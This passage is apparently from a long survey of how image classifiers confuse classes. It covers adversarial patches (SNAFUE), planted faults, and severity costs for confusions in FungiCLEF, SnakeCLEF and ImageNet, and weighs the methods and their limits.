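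The mistakes carried over less often to other models. Llama 3.2-VL repeated 11% of them on average, and the largest version of Qwen2-VL repeated 18%. Augustin and colleagues then collected 1,341 of the hardest images, which two people had checked, and tested them on models that hadn't been used to select them. GPT-4o-mini, the best of the four models in the main comparison, correctly answered "no" to 76.7%. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for models from 2026.

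DASH starts with a chosen target, the object in the question, and finds what the model mistakes for it. It therefore suits a tester who knows which false report would be dangerous but not what might cause it. However, DASH counts a mistake as systematic only if it finds enough similar images, so it may miss a scene that hardly anyone has photographed, even if the generator produced a convincing picture of it.

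## Generated patches that reveal false associations: feature-level adversaries and SNAFUE

A classifier can misname an object because of something next to it, like the nets around the crayfish in the DeepMind study. Some researchers search directly for visible features that, when added to a picture of one class, make the classifier answer with another. They add each feature as a patch, a small square picture pasted into a photograph. If a patch with a traffic light changes the answer from "bee" to "fly", the classifier has learned to treat traffic lights as evidence for flies, at least in pictures of bees.

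### Making a patch that people can recognise

Patches made by adjusting pixels directly usually look like coloured noise, and people learn very little from them. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, adjust the internal numbers of an image generator instead. The generator, a generative adversarial network called BigGAN, tends to produce shapes and textures that people can name. An input made to fool a network is called an adversary, so the researchers call their patches feature-level adversaries. They make one as follows:

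1. Generate a patch that will cover a sixteenth of a picture.
2. Change its colours, blur it, rotate it or tilt it at random, and paste it at a random place in a random photograph of the source class.
3. Run the classifier on the photograph and calculate how to change the generator's numbers to raise the target class's score.
4. Make a small change in that direction and repeat with new photographs.

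Since the photograph and the position keep changing, the patch has to contain something that works in many pictures.

As with DASH, the easiest solution would be to draw the target class itself, so Casper and colleagues add penalties for patches that give it away. The program minimises

loss = attack + *λ*₁ × roughness + *λ*₂ × fakeness + *λ*₃ × vagueness − *λ*₄ × distance from target

The attack term is −log of the target's softmax score for the patched photograph. Roughness measures abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The last three terms depend only on the patch. Fakeness is low if BigGAN's discriminator classifies the patch as a real photograph, and vagueness is low if a second classifier confidently assigns the patch to any one class. The distance from the target is −log of the second classifier's score for the target class. It is subtracted from the loss, so minimising the loss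 favours patches that don't look like the target. The *λ*s set the weight of each term.

A patch disguised as something else sometimes still resembles its target class. One patch aimed at "pufferfish" clearly shows a crane at full size, but its colours and markings resemble a pufferfish's, and these may be all that is visible when the patch is small.

Generated patches are far more effective than pictures of the target. When the researchers used shrunken photographs of the target class as patches, the target's average score was only 0.0024. They also printed the best ten of 100 generated patches and photographed each next to nine objects, such as a banana and a toaster. The target's average score in these photographs was 0.312, so the effect doesn't depend on inserting the patches digitally.

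### Bees, flies and traffic lights

A patch only suggests what the classifier may have learned, and a person has to turn that suggestion into a testable hypothesis. For the source class "bee" and the target class "fly", Casper and colleagues made several patches for a ResNet-50 and looked for common features. The patches showed coloured circles, so the researchers hypothesised that adding colourful balls to an image of a bee would make the classifier label it "fly".

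A traffic light is a real object with coloured circles, so they pasted a photograph of one into photographs of bees. This is a copy/paste test, in which both the patch and the background are natural images. In the published example, the classifier gave the original picture a score of 55% for "bee" and the patched one 97% for "fly".

For comparison, the researchers generated images that raised the score for "fly" without starting from a bee. Little in these images resembled a traffic light. Patches made to turn traffic lights into flies also looked different from those made to turn bees into flies. The association therefore seems to depend on the bee, so a tester who studied only the class "fly" could easily miss it.

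Casper and colleagues tried at most ten natural pictures for this pair, and they show results only for the six bee photographs, out of 50, in which the score for "fly" rose most. They also made these patches without the three disguise terms, so a person had to ignore anything that looked like a fly.

### SNAFUE: finding the natural patch automatically

Looking for a common theme in the patches and then for photographs that match it takes too long for thousands of class pairs. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, automate both steps with SNAFUE, short for Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings. For each class pair, SNAFUE does the following:

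1. Make 30 synthetic patches with BigGAN and keep the ten that fool the classifier best.
2. Run the classifier on each of these patches alone and record the activations just before its final layer as the patch's embedding.
3. Compare these embeddings with those of about a quarter of a million natural images, which need no labels.
4. Discard any natural image for which the classifier ranks the target class in its top ten, and keep the 300 that are most similar to a synthetic patch.
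5. Paste each of the 300 into the 50 validation photographs of the source class at random positions, and keep the ten that raise the target's score most.

The embeddings come from the classifier under test, so "similar" means similar to that classifier. A photograph that looks nothing like the synthetic patch to a person can still be a close match. Before the comparison, SNAFUE also gives each number in the synthetic embeddings the weight

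weight = max(0, 1 − standard deviation / mean)

calculated over the ten synthetic patches. Numbers on which the patches disagree count for little, because they probably have nothing to do with the confusion. More successful patches also count for more.

Casper and colleagues first tried to reproduce the nine successful copy/paste examples they knew of for ImageNet classifiers, all of which people had found by hand. Three came from *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), which maps the features a classifier has learned, and three, including the bee and the fly, came from their own earlier work. SNAFUE found working natural patches for all nine pairs, and in most cases the patches showed features similar to the ones people had found.

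### What SNAFUE found in 5,100 class pairs

For the main search, Casper and colleagues used a ResNet-18, a smaller network in the same family as ResNet-50. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, they chose as targets the five other classes with the highest average softmax scores on that class's validation photographs. Average scores can rank a pair even when no test image of the first class was misclassified as the second. The resulting 5,000 pairs are 0.5% of all ordered pairs.

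A second search used pairs chosen for their possible harm. The concern was cars that fail to detect pedestrians, so the search paired ten classes of clothing, which often appears with people, with ten traffic-related targets, such as "fire engine" and "street sign".

| | Similar classes | Clothing → traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Class pairs | 5,000 | 100 |
| Natural patches kept | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| Patches with a success rate of at least 50% | 3,451 (6.9%) | 1 (0.1%) |
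| Pairs with at least one fooled photograph | 4,999 | 87 |

The success rate is the share of source photographs that the classifier assigns to the target with the patch, minus the share without it. Of the 5,000 similar pairs, 963 had at least one patch with a success rate of 50% or more. These are presumably the basis for the claim of "hundreds" of easily described weaknesses. Among the examples:

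- a cat makes an envelope a "carton";
- young children make a tandem bicycle a "tricycle";
- black and white birds make the classifier answer "killer whale";
- red or orange cars make it answer "fiddler crab".

Casper and colleagues attribute the first two to bias in the training photographs and the last two to the classifier representing different things in the same way.

For comparison, they pasted in pieces cut from photographs of the target class, with the same amount of screening, and 10.4% of these reached a success rate of 50%. Well-chosen pictures of other things reached that rate about two thirds as often.

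The last row of the table is much weaker evidence. Ten patches in 50 photographs give each pair 500 chances, and a pasted patch covers about 15% of the picture, which may be enough to hide what distinguishes a bee from a fly. The reported control can't separate this effect from the effect of the patch's content, but a control with randomly chosen photographs would have measured it. The success rates are probably also a little too high, because the same 50 photographs were used to choose the patches and to score them.

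SNAFUE worked well on similar classes, many of which are harmless to confuse, and poorly on the pairs chosen for their relevance to safety. It rarely found a natural object that triggered the clothing confusions, but these may still be dangerous, because synthetic patches usually fooled the classifier on more than half of the clothing photographs.

Some successful patches are also unhelpful. SNAFUE made the classifier label hippopotamuses as Indian elephants by pasting in images of African elephants, which its filter allowed because it excludes only the exact target class. Patches that made the classifier mistake one dog breed for another had brown animals, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass in common, so nobody could tell which of these features mattered. Language models asked to summarise the patches recognised the cats and children but described the black and white birds only as birds,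 and the researchers found that people were clearly better at summarising the patches.

### What a pasted patch proves

A successful patch shows that a feature that should be irrelevant can sway the classifier, but it provides little information about how often that feature and the source class appear together. Suppose that one bee photograph in 100,000 includes a traffic light. Even if the classifier labelled all of those photographs "fly", the confusion rate would rise by only 0.001 percentage points. Children on tandems are more common, so that confusion deserves attention sooner, but SNAFUE's output doesn't distinguish the two cases. A pasted object also looks different from one that was really in the scene, because it has sharp edges and is often the wrong size.

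Casper and colleagues don't claim to measure how often these errors occur in use. They argue for natural patches because people can understand and check them. In a synthetic patch, a person may notice circles while a faint pattern fools the classifier. If photographs of real traffic lights have the same effect, a hidden pattern is a much less likely explanation. They add that classifiers in real use often fail on unusual combinations of natural features, which synthetic patches don't resemble.

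This is a good argument for using SNAFUE to generate hypotheses. For example, anyone can test whether the presence of children makes a classifier mistake a tandem for a tricycle by running it on ordinary photographs of families on tandems. This would also give a confusion rate for that subgroup, but the copy/paste experiments don't include such a test.

### Planted faults and later tests

*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) tests such tools on known errors, as Metzen and colleagues did with PromptAttack. Casper, Li and colleagues planted 12 faults in a ResNet-50 by retraining it on altered data. For example, a smiley face made it label an image "bullfrog", and a fork made it label one "cicada". They then applied nine tools, including SNAFUE and two that generate feature-level patches. Each of 1,000 people saw pictures from one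 tool or from all nine, and chose the trigger for each fault from eight options.

SNAFUE and the two patch generators were among the best tools, but people using any single tool chose the right answer no more than half the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. None of them worked for the four faults triggered by a change in the style of the whole picture, such as a jaguar-skin texture. In a separate test, the researchers added the four planted patches to SNAFUE's candidate images, and it ranked only two of them in its top ten.

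Casper and colleagues warn that planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, because retraining tends to create a very strong link between trigger and answer. The multiple-choice format also makes the faults easier to identify, since a tester in practice has no list of eight options.

Entrants in a public contest on the same network did not have that help for four more faults, whose triggers the organisers kept secret. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that the entry using SNAFUE identified one of the four. Two of its wrong guesses were "barrel" for the target "drum", where the trigger was a carrot, and "boxing gloves" for "punching bag", where the trigger was a potted plant. Like the African elephants, these guesses resemble the target or belong with it.

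Two other entries identified all four triggers. One was a modified patch generator, which also set a new record on the original 12 faults, and the other tested the network's sensitivity to a long list of words. Both compared the altered network with an unaltered one, which helps separate the planted association from everything else the network has learned. A tester looking for natural mistakes can't do this, because there is no faultless copy of the network to compare with.

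All of these experiments used ResNets, a design from 2015. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, tested a related idea on a vision transformer from CLIP. They found that single neurons respond to several unrelated things, such as ships and cars. For a given class pair, their program collects words that the most relevant neurons link to the wrong class. A language model then writes scenes that combine these words with the right class, and a text-to-image model draws them, so the added objects are part of the scene rather than pasted on as a square.

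The researchers removed images that showed the wrong class or lacked the right one. Across five class pairs, between 5.3% and 22.7% of images fooled the classifier, with the highest rate for dogs mistaken for deer. With words from randomly chosen neurons, at most 1.3% did. However, the classifier had only two possible answers in each test. With a full label set, it might have named the added object instead, for example by answering "elephant" for a picture of a cat next to an elephant.

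## Setting the cost of confusions in advance: road users, fungi and snakes

Tools such as PromptAttack and SNAFUE find confusions but don't measure how much harm each one does. The risk formula needs a severity for every ordered pair of classes, and a million pairs are too many to judge one at a time. It is quicker to sort the classes into a few groups and set one severity for each way of mistaking one group for another. Researchers have done this for road users, mushrooms and snakes.

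### Pedestrians, vehicles and empty road

Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks*, grade the mistakes of a self-driving car's classifier by how dangerous they are. "Background" means that there is no object, and more plus signs mean a worse mistake:

| Image shows | Answer "pedestrian" | Answer "vehicle" | Answer "background" |
|---|---|---|---|
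| pedestrian | correct | ++ | ++++ |
| vehicle | + | correct | +++ |
| background | + | + | correct |

Missing a pedestrian altogether is the worst mistake, because pedestrians have no protection in a collision. Cheng and colleagues suggest penalizing mistakes by severity in training as well as in testing, so that the network learns to avoid the worst ones.

The plus signs rank the mistakes but don't specify how much worse one is than another, so they can't go into the risk formula. Suppose a classifier misses 0.1% of pedestrians, a mistake rated four plus signs, and sees a vehicle in 1% of empty scenes, a mistake rated one. Suppose also that pedestrians and empty scenes are equally common. If each plus sign is worth one point, the false vehicle detections carry more risk (0.01 against 0.004), but if each extra plus sign means ten times the harm, the missed pedestrians carry far more (1 against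 0.01).

*Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Geissler, Qutub and colleagues, 2021) sorts the 11 classes of a traffic-camera data set into vulnerable road users, other road users and background. A confusion has severity 1 if the answer belongs to a less vulnerable group than the true class, and 0 otherwise. Mistaking a pedestrian for a car is therefore critical, but the reverse isn't, because it would usually only make the vehicle more cautious. Ranking the three groups is enough to set the severity of all 110 ordered pairs of classes. The critical confusions are the ones with two or more plus signs in the table above.

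Geissler and colleagues studied memory errors, which can occur when radiation or electrical interference flips a bit in a computer's memory and corrupts one of a neural network's numbers. They deliberately flipped bits while a ResNet-50 classified 1,100 images that it normally got right. When the flips hit the network's stored weights, less than 41% of the resulting misclassifications were critical. When they hit its intermediate results, the share was higher but below 78%. Corrupted weights mostly led to the answer "car", which is usually harmless by this rule, while corrupted intermediate results most often led to "background", which is always critical.

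The researchers also used the severity rule to check that their repairs didn't remove only the harmless errors. When they added layers that reset implausibly large numbers inside the network, critical errors fell roughly in proportion to the total number of errors.

These shares don't apply to ordinary confusions, which have other causes. The test also used 100 images of every class, whereas some classes are much more common than others on a real street. A severity of 0 for false alarms is lenient, since a car that brakes hard for a pedestrian who isn't there may be hit from behind. Cheng and colleagues give that mistake one plus sign.

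### One mark per species

Grouping saves much more work when there are thousands of classes. FungiCLEF is a yearly competition in recognising fungi from photographs, most of which members of the public submit to the Atlas of Danish Fungi. The 2023 training set covers 1,604 species, which make 2,571,212 ordered pairs. But if someone marks each species as poisonous or not, which takes 1,604 decisions, four costs cover every pair. Picek, Šulc and colleagues (2023), in *Overview of FungiCLEF 2023*, define the cost of answering *q* when the true species is *y* as

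- 0 if *y* and *q* are both poisonous or both not;
- 100 if *y* is poisonous and *q* is not;
- 1 if *q* is poisonous and *y* is not.

This measure does not penalize naming the wrong species as long as the poison label is right. A second measure therefore adds 1 each time the species is wrong.

SnakeCLEF, a sister competition for snakes, had 1,784 species in 2023, or 3,180,872 ordered pairs. Picek, Chamidullin and colleagues (2023), in *Overview of SnakeCLEF 2023*, also mark each species once, as venomous or harmless. The costs of a wrong answer in the two competitions are:

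| Confusion | FungiCLEF, poison only | FungiCLEF, poison and species | SnakeCLEF |
|---|---|---|---|
| dangerous taken for harmless | 100 | 101 | 5 |
| harmless taken for dangerous | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| dangerous taken for another dangerous | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| harmless taken for another harmless | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With a cost of 100, a rare confusion can rank above a common one. Suppose a classifier labels 0.1% of the pictures of a poisonous species as an edible one, and 5% of the pictures of an edible species as another edible one, a harmless confusion with a cost of 1. The expected cost per picture is 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 for the first confusion and 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 for the second, so the first deserves attention sooner although it is 50 times rarer. This assumes that people photograph the two species equally often. If they photograph the edible species more than twice as often as the poisonous one, the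 harmless confusion comes first.

High costs also make gaps in the measurements matter more. If a pair has no confusions in 50 photographs, the limit on its confusion rate is still 5.8%. At a cost of 100, that pair could contribute up to 5.8, far more than either confusion in the example.

SnakeCLEF has a second score, which runs from 0 to 100 and is better when higher. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Watch out Venomous Snake Species*, write it most clearly:

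score = [F1 + (100 − *hh*) + 2(100 − *hv*) + 2(100 − *vv*) + 5(100 − *vh*)] / 11

Here *vh* is the percentage of venomous snakes mistaken for harmless ones, *hv* is the reverse, and *hh* and *vv* are the percentages of confusions within each group. F1, short for macro F1, measures how well the classifier recognises each species, with all species weighted equally. Mistaking another 10% of venomous snakes for harmless ones lowers the score by about 4.5 points, as much as losing 50 points of F1. However, a very poor classifier can still score well above zero, and one entry with an F1 of zero scored 39.88.

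### How the costs changed the rankings

FungiCLEF scored the same entries in several ways, which makes it easy to see what the costs do. These are the average costs per observation on the final test set in 2023, where lower is better:

| Entry | Wrong species | Poison only | Poison and species | Unknown species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| meng18 | 0.249 | 0.153 | 0.403 | 1.90 |
| word2vector | 0.380 | 0.268 | 0.648 | 2.94 |
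| stefanwolf | 0.417 | 0.194 | 0.611 | 3.63 |
| SSSAMMMM | 0.467 | 0.412 | 0.879 | 3.68 |

The winning team, which had added a penalty for poison errors to its training, came first on every measure, but second place depended on how errors were weighted. The team word2vector named more species correctly than stefanwolf, but it mistook 9.73% of the poisonous specimens for edible ones, compared with stefanwolf's 6.73%, and it dropped to third when poison errors were counted. The last column is for biologists looking for species that are new to the database. It uses a penalty of 10 for missing an unknown species and 0.1 for wrongly answering "unknown", and word2vector was second again on this measure.

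The ranking depends on the choice of 100 as the penalty for mistaking a poisonous species for an edible one. The published figures are consistent with each other only if about 2.5% of the test observations showed poisonous species. With that share, stefanwolf beats word2vector on the combined measure only if the penalty is more than about 50. At a penalty of 20, word2vector would have taken second place.

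In 2024, the first-place entry was less accurate than the runner-up. *Fine-Grained Classification for Poisonous Fungi Identification with Transfer Learning* (Chiu, Heil and colleagues, 2024) gives the public leaderboard, on which the top entry identified 70.78% of the observations correctly and the runner-up 76.06%. The top entry ranked higher on the combined measure because its poison cost was 0.070, compared with 0.168 for the runner-up. Chiu and colleagues found the same conflict between accuracy and poison cost in their own work. Averaging the outputs of two classifiers raised accuracy to 78.0%, higher than either reached alone, but the combination had a higher poison cost than the better of the two.

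SnakeCLEF's 2023 result is similar. Hu and colleagues won with a macro F1 of 53.58%, although the runner-up reached 61.39%. The total cost of their confusions over the whole test set was 908, compared with 1,409 for the runner-up. The difference came entirely from India, where the totals were 648 and 1,170. In Central America, the runner-up did slightly better, with 239 against 260, so by these costs it would have been the better choice for a clinic in Costa Rica.

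Picek and colleagues suspect that a simple rule decided the snake contest. When the classifier was unsure, Hu and colleagues answered with a venomous species if its five most likely answers included one. The rule raised their score on the public test set from 91.98 to 93.65.

The costs determine how cautious such a rule should be. Let *p* be the probability that a mushroom is poisonous. With FungiCLEF's poison-only costs, answering with an edible species costs 100*p* on average, and answering with a poisonous one costs 1 − *p*. The poisonous answer therefore has the lower average cost whenever *p* is above 1/101, or about 1%. With SnakeCLEF's costs, if *p* is the probability that a snake is venomous and the exact species will be wrong either way, answering "harmless" costs 1 + 4*p* on average and answering "venomous" costs 2, so the threshold is 25%. A mushroom app that used the 1% threshold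 would warn its users about many edible mushrooms, and they might stop taking the warnings seriously.

*Overview of FungiCLEF 2023*, *Overview of SnakeCLEF 2023* and *Watch out Venomous Snake Species* each contain a sentence that reverses which direction of confusion is dangerous, so even specialists make this mistake. The sentence in the FungiCLEF paper swaps the two confusion rates, but the scores are consistent only if the higher rate is for poisonous species mistaken for edible ones.

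In *Overview of SnakeCLEF 2024*, Picek, Hrúz and Durso (2024) kept the costs and the 1,784 species from 2023 so that they could compare the two years. The winner's score for India fell from 89.74 to 81.16, which they attribute mainly to stricter limits on computing power that none of the 2023 entries would have met. The drop matters because an app meant for remote areas may have equally limited computing power. *Overview of FungiCLEF 2024* (2024) still lists reducing confusion between edible and poisonous species among the competition's aims.

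*FungiTastic* (Picek, Janoušková and colleagues, 2024) applies FungiCLEF's costs of 100 and 1 to a larger set of fungi, with 2,829 species in its main training set. The 2025 version of the paper keeps these costs. But the paper's tests of standard classifiers report accuracy and F1 rather than cost. For the rarest species, those with fewer than five training observations, the main measure is plain accuracy, which counts mistaking a poisonous species for an edible one the same as any other mistake.

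### What a single cost leaves out

FungiCLEF penalises mistaking a poisonous mushroom for an edible one 100 times as heavily as the reverse, while SnakeCLEF uses a ratio of only 2.5 for mistaking a venomous snake for a harmless one. The difference looks odd, since either mistake can kill. The SnakeCLEF organisers say that they chose their numbers to illustrate the idea and don't claim the numbers match real risks.

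SnakeCLEF's costs rest on the simplifying assumption that one antivenom works for every bite and does no serious harm to a healthy person. There are actually hundreds of antivenoms, each effective against certain species, and the right one isn't always available. Unneeded antivenom can also cause a severe allergic reaction or even death. Realistic costs would depend on the venom, the side effects of the treatment, the patient and how people use the classifier's answer. SnakeCLEF always gives a cost of 2 to mistaking one venomous species for another. That mistake hardly matters to a hiker who only wants to know whether to step back, but if a doctor is choosing an antivenom, it could be as bad as mistaking a venomous snake for a harmless one.

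FungiCLEF's poison-only measure also leaves out some dangerous confusions. Mistaking a deadly mushroom for one that only upsets the stomach has zero cost, because both species are poisonous. That may be fine for someone deciding what to pick, but not for a hospital deciding whether to send home a patient who has eaten the mushroom.

Which species to mark as poisonous is open to dispute. *Overview of FungiCLEF 2023* divides species into poisonous ones and all others, so, read literally, it groups inedible but non-poisonous fungi with edible ones. In *FungiTastic*, Picek and colleagues label non-edible species as poisonous, because these can also cause serious health problems. This is safer for foragers, but it gives a deadly species and a merely inedible one the same mark. With 1,604 species, changing one species' mark changes the poison cost of all 3,206 ordered pairs that include it.

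The cost formula needs a poison mark for every answer, but some species have none. In FungiCLEF's final test set for 2023, 2,183 of the 3,299 species were absent from the training data, and the correct answer for all of them was "unknown". An unknown mushroom may be poisonous or edible. A cautious app would treat "unknown" as poisonous, which protects the user if the classifier answers "unknown" for a new species, but not if it confidently labels that species as an edible one.

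Finer groups would solve some of these problems with a manageable amount of work. With *k* groups, a tester has to set at most *k*² costs, so ten grades of toxicity would need at most 100, regardless of the number of species. Snake experts could group venomous species by the antivenom that treats them. Someone would still have to assign every species to a group, and the experts would have to agree on more than whether a species is poisonous or venomous.

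Even good marks leave many pairs with the same cost. SnakeCLEF's 2023 data include 43 venomous and 125 harmless species from India, which make 28,056 ordered pairs. In 5,375 of these, the classifier would mistake a venomous snake for a harmless one, and each has a cost of 5. Marking species as venomous or harmless takes four fifths of the pairs off the urgent list, but a reviewer can rank the rest only by how common each snake is and how often the classifier confuses it. Some candidates are obvious to a snake expert, such as venomous kraits and the harmless wolfsnakes that closely resemble them.

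## Judging severity by taxonomy and by expert review: ImageNet

FungiCLEF could set its penalties quickly because each species is either poisonous or not, but most ImageNet classes, such as envelope and goblet, can't be classed as dangerous or safe in general. Researchers have therefore tried to grade ImageNet confusions without a table of penalties, either by measuring how far apart the two classes are in a taxonomy such as WordNet, or by having people judge a classifier's errors after it makes them.

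### Distance in a tree of words

ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, so the tree already exists. Deng, Berg and colleagues (2010), in *What does classifying more than 10,000 image categories tell us?*, use it to define a distance. The height of a category is the number of steps on the longest path from it down to a class with nothing below it. The lowest common ancestor of two classes is the most specific category that contains both, and

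distance(*A*, *B*) = height of the lowest common ancestor of *A* and *B*

In one example, a classifier labels a whipsnake "sundial". The smallest category containing both is very general and has height 16 in the tree, so the mistake has a severity of 16. Labelling the whipsnake "ribbon snake" has a severity of 3, because both are snakes. These scores understate the difference, since one step up the tree can more than double the number of classes below.

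WordNet distance is a good guide to which classes look alike. Deng and colleagues found that their best method was more than three times as accurate on 200 randomly chosen classes as on 134 kinds of fungus, which lie close together in WordNet. Their classifiers date from 2010, but the DeepMind study also found this kind of error common enough to filter out. A severity measure based on this distance therefore gives the lowest values to the most likely confusions.

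This is a serious fault when one of two similar classes is deadly. Two online dictionaries that draw on WordNet list "agaric" as the parent of both the edible Caesar's mushroom and the death cap (HyperDic's *royal agaric* and ConceptNet's *death cap*). Mistaking the death cap for the edible species therefore counts as a minor error, and the DeepMind filter would ignore it, whereas FungiCLEF would give it a penalty of 100. According to the definition in WordNet's *Amanita phalloides*, the death cap differs from edible *Agaricus* mushrooms only in its white gills, but definitions don't affect the distance.

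The distance can also be too large. Deng and colleagues point out that tuna the fish and tuna the food are far apart in the tree because one is under "fish" and the other under "food". The distance between two classes at the bottom of the tree is the same in both directions, so it can't distinguish a missed pedestrian from a false alarm.

In *Making Better Mistakes*, Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019) argue for using the distance again. They give the example of a self-driving car, where mistaking a person for a tree is much worse than mistaking a lamppost for a tree. By distance in WordNet's hierarchy, the lamppost mistake would be the worse one, because people and trees are both under "organism" while lampposts are further away, among manufactured objects.

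### Fewer mistakes or milder ones

ImageNet's yearly contest once reported a score based on this distance, but the organisers dropped it because it ranked the entries in the same order as ordinary accuracy. The likely reason, according to Bertinetto and colleagues, is that the score averages over all images and counts correct answers as zero, so it mostly reflects how many mistakes a classifier makes. When they averaged over the mistakes alone, they found that the mistakes of well-known networks had stayed about as severe over the years, even though the networks had become far more accurate.

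They then tried to train networks to make milder mistakes. One method treats each answer as a series of choices down the tree, such as "animal", then "dog", then "husky", and gives more weight to the choices near the top. On 608 ImageNet classes, a strong version of this lowered the average distance of a mistake from 6.97 to 6.58, but raised the error rate from 31.6% to 37.2%. Multiplying the two gives the average distance over all images, with correct answers counted as zero. This rose from 2.20 to 2.45 because the increase in mistakes outweighed the drop in their severity. On a set of 1,010 species, a weaker version lowered the average distance of a mistake from 2.43 to 2.33 with almost no change in the error rate.

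Bertinetto and colleagues also shuffled the positions of the species in the tree and trained the networks again. The mistakes were far more severe when measured on the shuffled tree, probably because networks have trouble separating classes that look alike. The same difficulty could limit training that penalizes mistakes about poisonous mushrooms, since some deadly mushrooms look like edible ones. The winners of FungiCLEF in 2023 did use such training, so the difficulty doesn't rule it out.

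### Errors that were faulty labels

Some recorded confusions need no severity at all, because the classifier was right. For *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020), researchers at Google Brain and DeepMind looked for three faults in the validation labels:

- An image may show several objects but have only one label. A picture of a desk with a monitor, a keyboard and a mouse counts as an error unless the classifier names the right one.
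- The original annotators judged one proposed label at a time, so they accepted "quill" for a feather boa and "passenger car" for a school bus.
- Some classes are practically duplicates, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

To correct the labels, Beyer and colleagues collected likely labels from six classifiers. They kept the original label if all six classifiers agreed with it. For the other 24,889 of the 50,000 images, five people judged every proposed label. The researchers discarded the 3,163 images that ended up with no label.

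With the new labels, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 rose from 76.1% to 82.9%. The original ImageNet labels were correct for 90.0% of the images, slightly less than the best classifiers of the time. A confusion matrix based on the old labels therefore contains many entries that a reviewer should discard before ranking the rest.

Beyer and colleagues also showed people some of the remaining apparent mistakes and asked what had gone wrong. More accurate classifiers made fewer clear mistakes, but the raters could not decide many cases involving similar classes. The raters were not experts, and telling apart two breeds of dog or two species of lizard often requires expertise.

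### Five reviewers and 676 mistakes

Two years later, Vasudevan, Caine and three colleagues from Google and the University of California, Berkeley, reviewed every remaining mistake of a strong classifier themselves (*When does dough become a bagel?*, 2022). The classifier, ViT-3B, is a vision transformer with three billion parameters and an accuracy of 89.5% on the original labels. They used about 20,000 validation images that an earlier panel had checked for additional acceptable labels. The panel had found more than one valid label for roughly a fifth of the images. Even with these labels accepted, ViT-3B made 676 apparent mistakes.

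The reviewers compared each answer with the labels, a guide to the classes and other images of the class. When they disagreed about an answer that no earlier classifier had given, they discussed it and voted. Checking an answer could take considerable research. For example, the reviewers confirmed that one "taxi" answer was right by identifying the city from a bridge in the background and then looking up what its taxis looked like.

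In the end, they judged that 298 of the 676 answers were correct or unclear, or that the original label was at fault. One image labelled "bee", which ViT-3B had called a fly, showed a bee-fly, which is a kind of fly. That left 378 real mistakes. They repeated the process for Greedy Soups, a classifier made by averaging the settings of several trained networks, which made 249. They sorted all of these into four categories:

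| Category | Example or description | ViT-3B | Greedy Soups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained | one dog breed for another | 64.0% | 69.1% |
| Fine-grained, no class for the object | a chinchilla called a hamster | 14.3% | 10.4% |
| Spurious correlation | cluttered dishes called a dishwasher | 13.8% | 12.9% |
| Non-prototypical | an unusual example of its class | 7.9% | 7.6% |

Separately, they rated each mistake as major or minor. A mistake is major if a person who understands the class definitions would find it obviously wrong, such as calling pieces of dough a jigsaw puzzle. Mistaking a kuvasz for a Great Pyrenees, another large white dog, is minor. Of ViT-3B's mistakes, 40.7% were major, compared with 35.7% of Greedy Soups', a difference that could easily be due to chance.

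The expert categories agree only loosely with WordNet. The reviewers classified 80.9% of mistakes between classes with the same parent as fine-grained, but also 54.3% of mistakes between classes three levels apart. They even considered confusing "goblet" with "vase" a fine-grained error, although the two classes are four levels apart.

Expert review can correct such oddities, but it covers very few class pairs. The 378 mistakes involved 481 confusions, since one image can have several correct labels. Most pairs occurred only once or twice, and the two most common occurred five times each. Even if all 481 confusions had involved different pairs, they would make up less than 0.1% of ImageNet's 499,500 unordered pairs. Experts can also grade a confusion only after a classifier has made it on an available photograph.

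Vasudevan and colleagues collected 68 of the major mistakes, each made by at least three of four strong classifiers, as a test for later classifiers. The best of the other classifiers they tried got 42 of the 68 right and had an accuracy of 91.0% on the original labels. They found no statistical evidence that better classifiers fix major mistakes before minor ones.

### Automating the review

Five experts can't repeat this work for every new classifier. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that does much of it and reports results for 962 classifiers. The researchers first sorted most of the 1,000 classes into 161 groups, each containing classes that an untrained person could reasonably confuse. A mistake within a group counts as minor. The program checks the remaining mistakes for other explanations, such as an object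 with no class of its own or two classes that often appear together, and treats the rest as severe failures.

The share of severe failures fell as accuracy rose, especially above about 80% accuracy on the original labels. This seems to contradict Bertinetto and colleagues, who saw little change in severity. But their comparison ended in 2019, when few networks were that accurate, and they measured severity by distance in WordNet without removing faulty labels.

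Peychev and colleagues compared the program with the human reviewers on ViT-3B's 378 mistakes. Where the program found an explanation, it chose the same category as the reviewers in 73.1% of cases. But it classed only 62 mistakes as severe, while the reviewers rated about 154 as major. The program therefore gave a milder grade to at least 92 mistakes that looked obviously wrong to the reviewers. This is partly deliberate, since the program picks the least severe explanation that fits.

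### Human-like and non-human errors

Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026), in *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, try to catch severe errors while the classifier is in use. They call an error human-like if it is a plausible confusion and non-human if it is one that they expect a person to avoid. Their system works as follows:

1. A ResNet-50 classifies the picture and gives each class a softmax score.
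2. An error detector predicts from these scores whether the answer is wrong.
3. If so, a second added classifier predicts whether the error is human-like or non-human.
4. If it is non-human, the system switches to the highest-scoring class in the opposite group, for example from a benign class to a malignant one. Otherwise it keeps the original answer.

Both added classifiers are sets of small decision trees, so they take only about 0.1 milliseconds per image. They are trained on labeled images but don't need the true label when run on new ones. The ResNet-50 needs no retraining.

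In practice, "non-human" means only that the answer falls in the wrong group. The groups are cats and dogs for pets, and benign and malignant for skin lesions and prostate tissue. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates did not test which errors people make, and they acknowledge that people may make some of the "non-human" errors on skin lesions.

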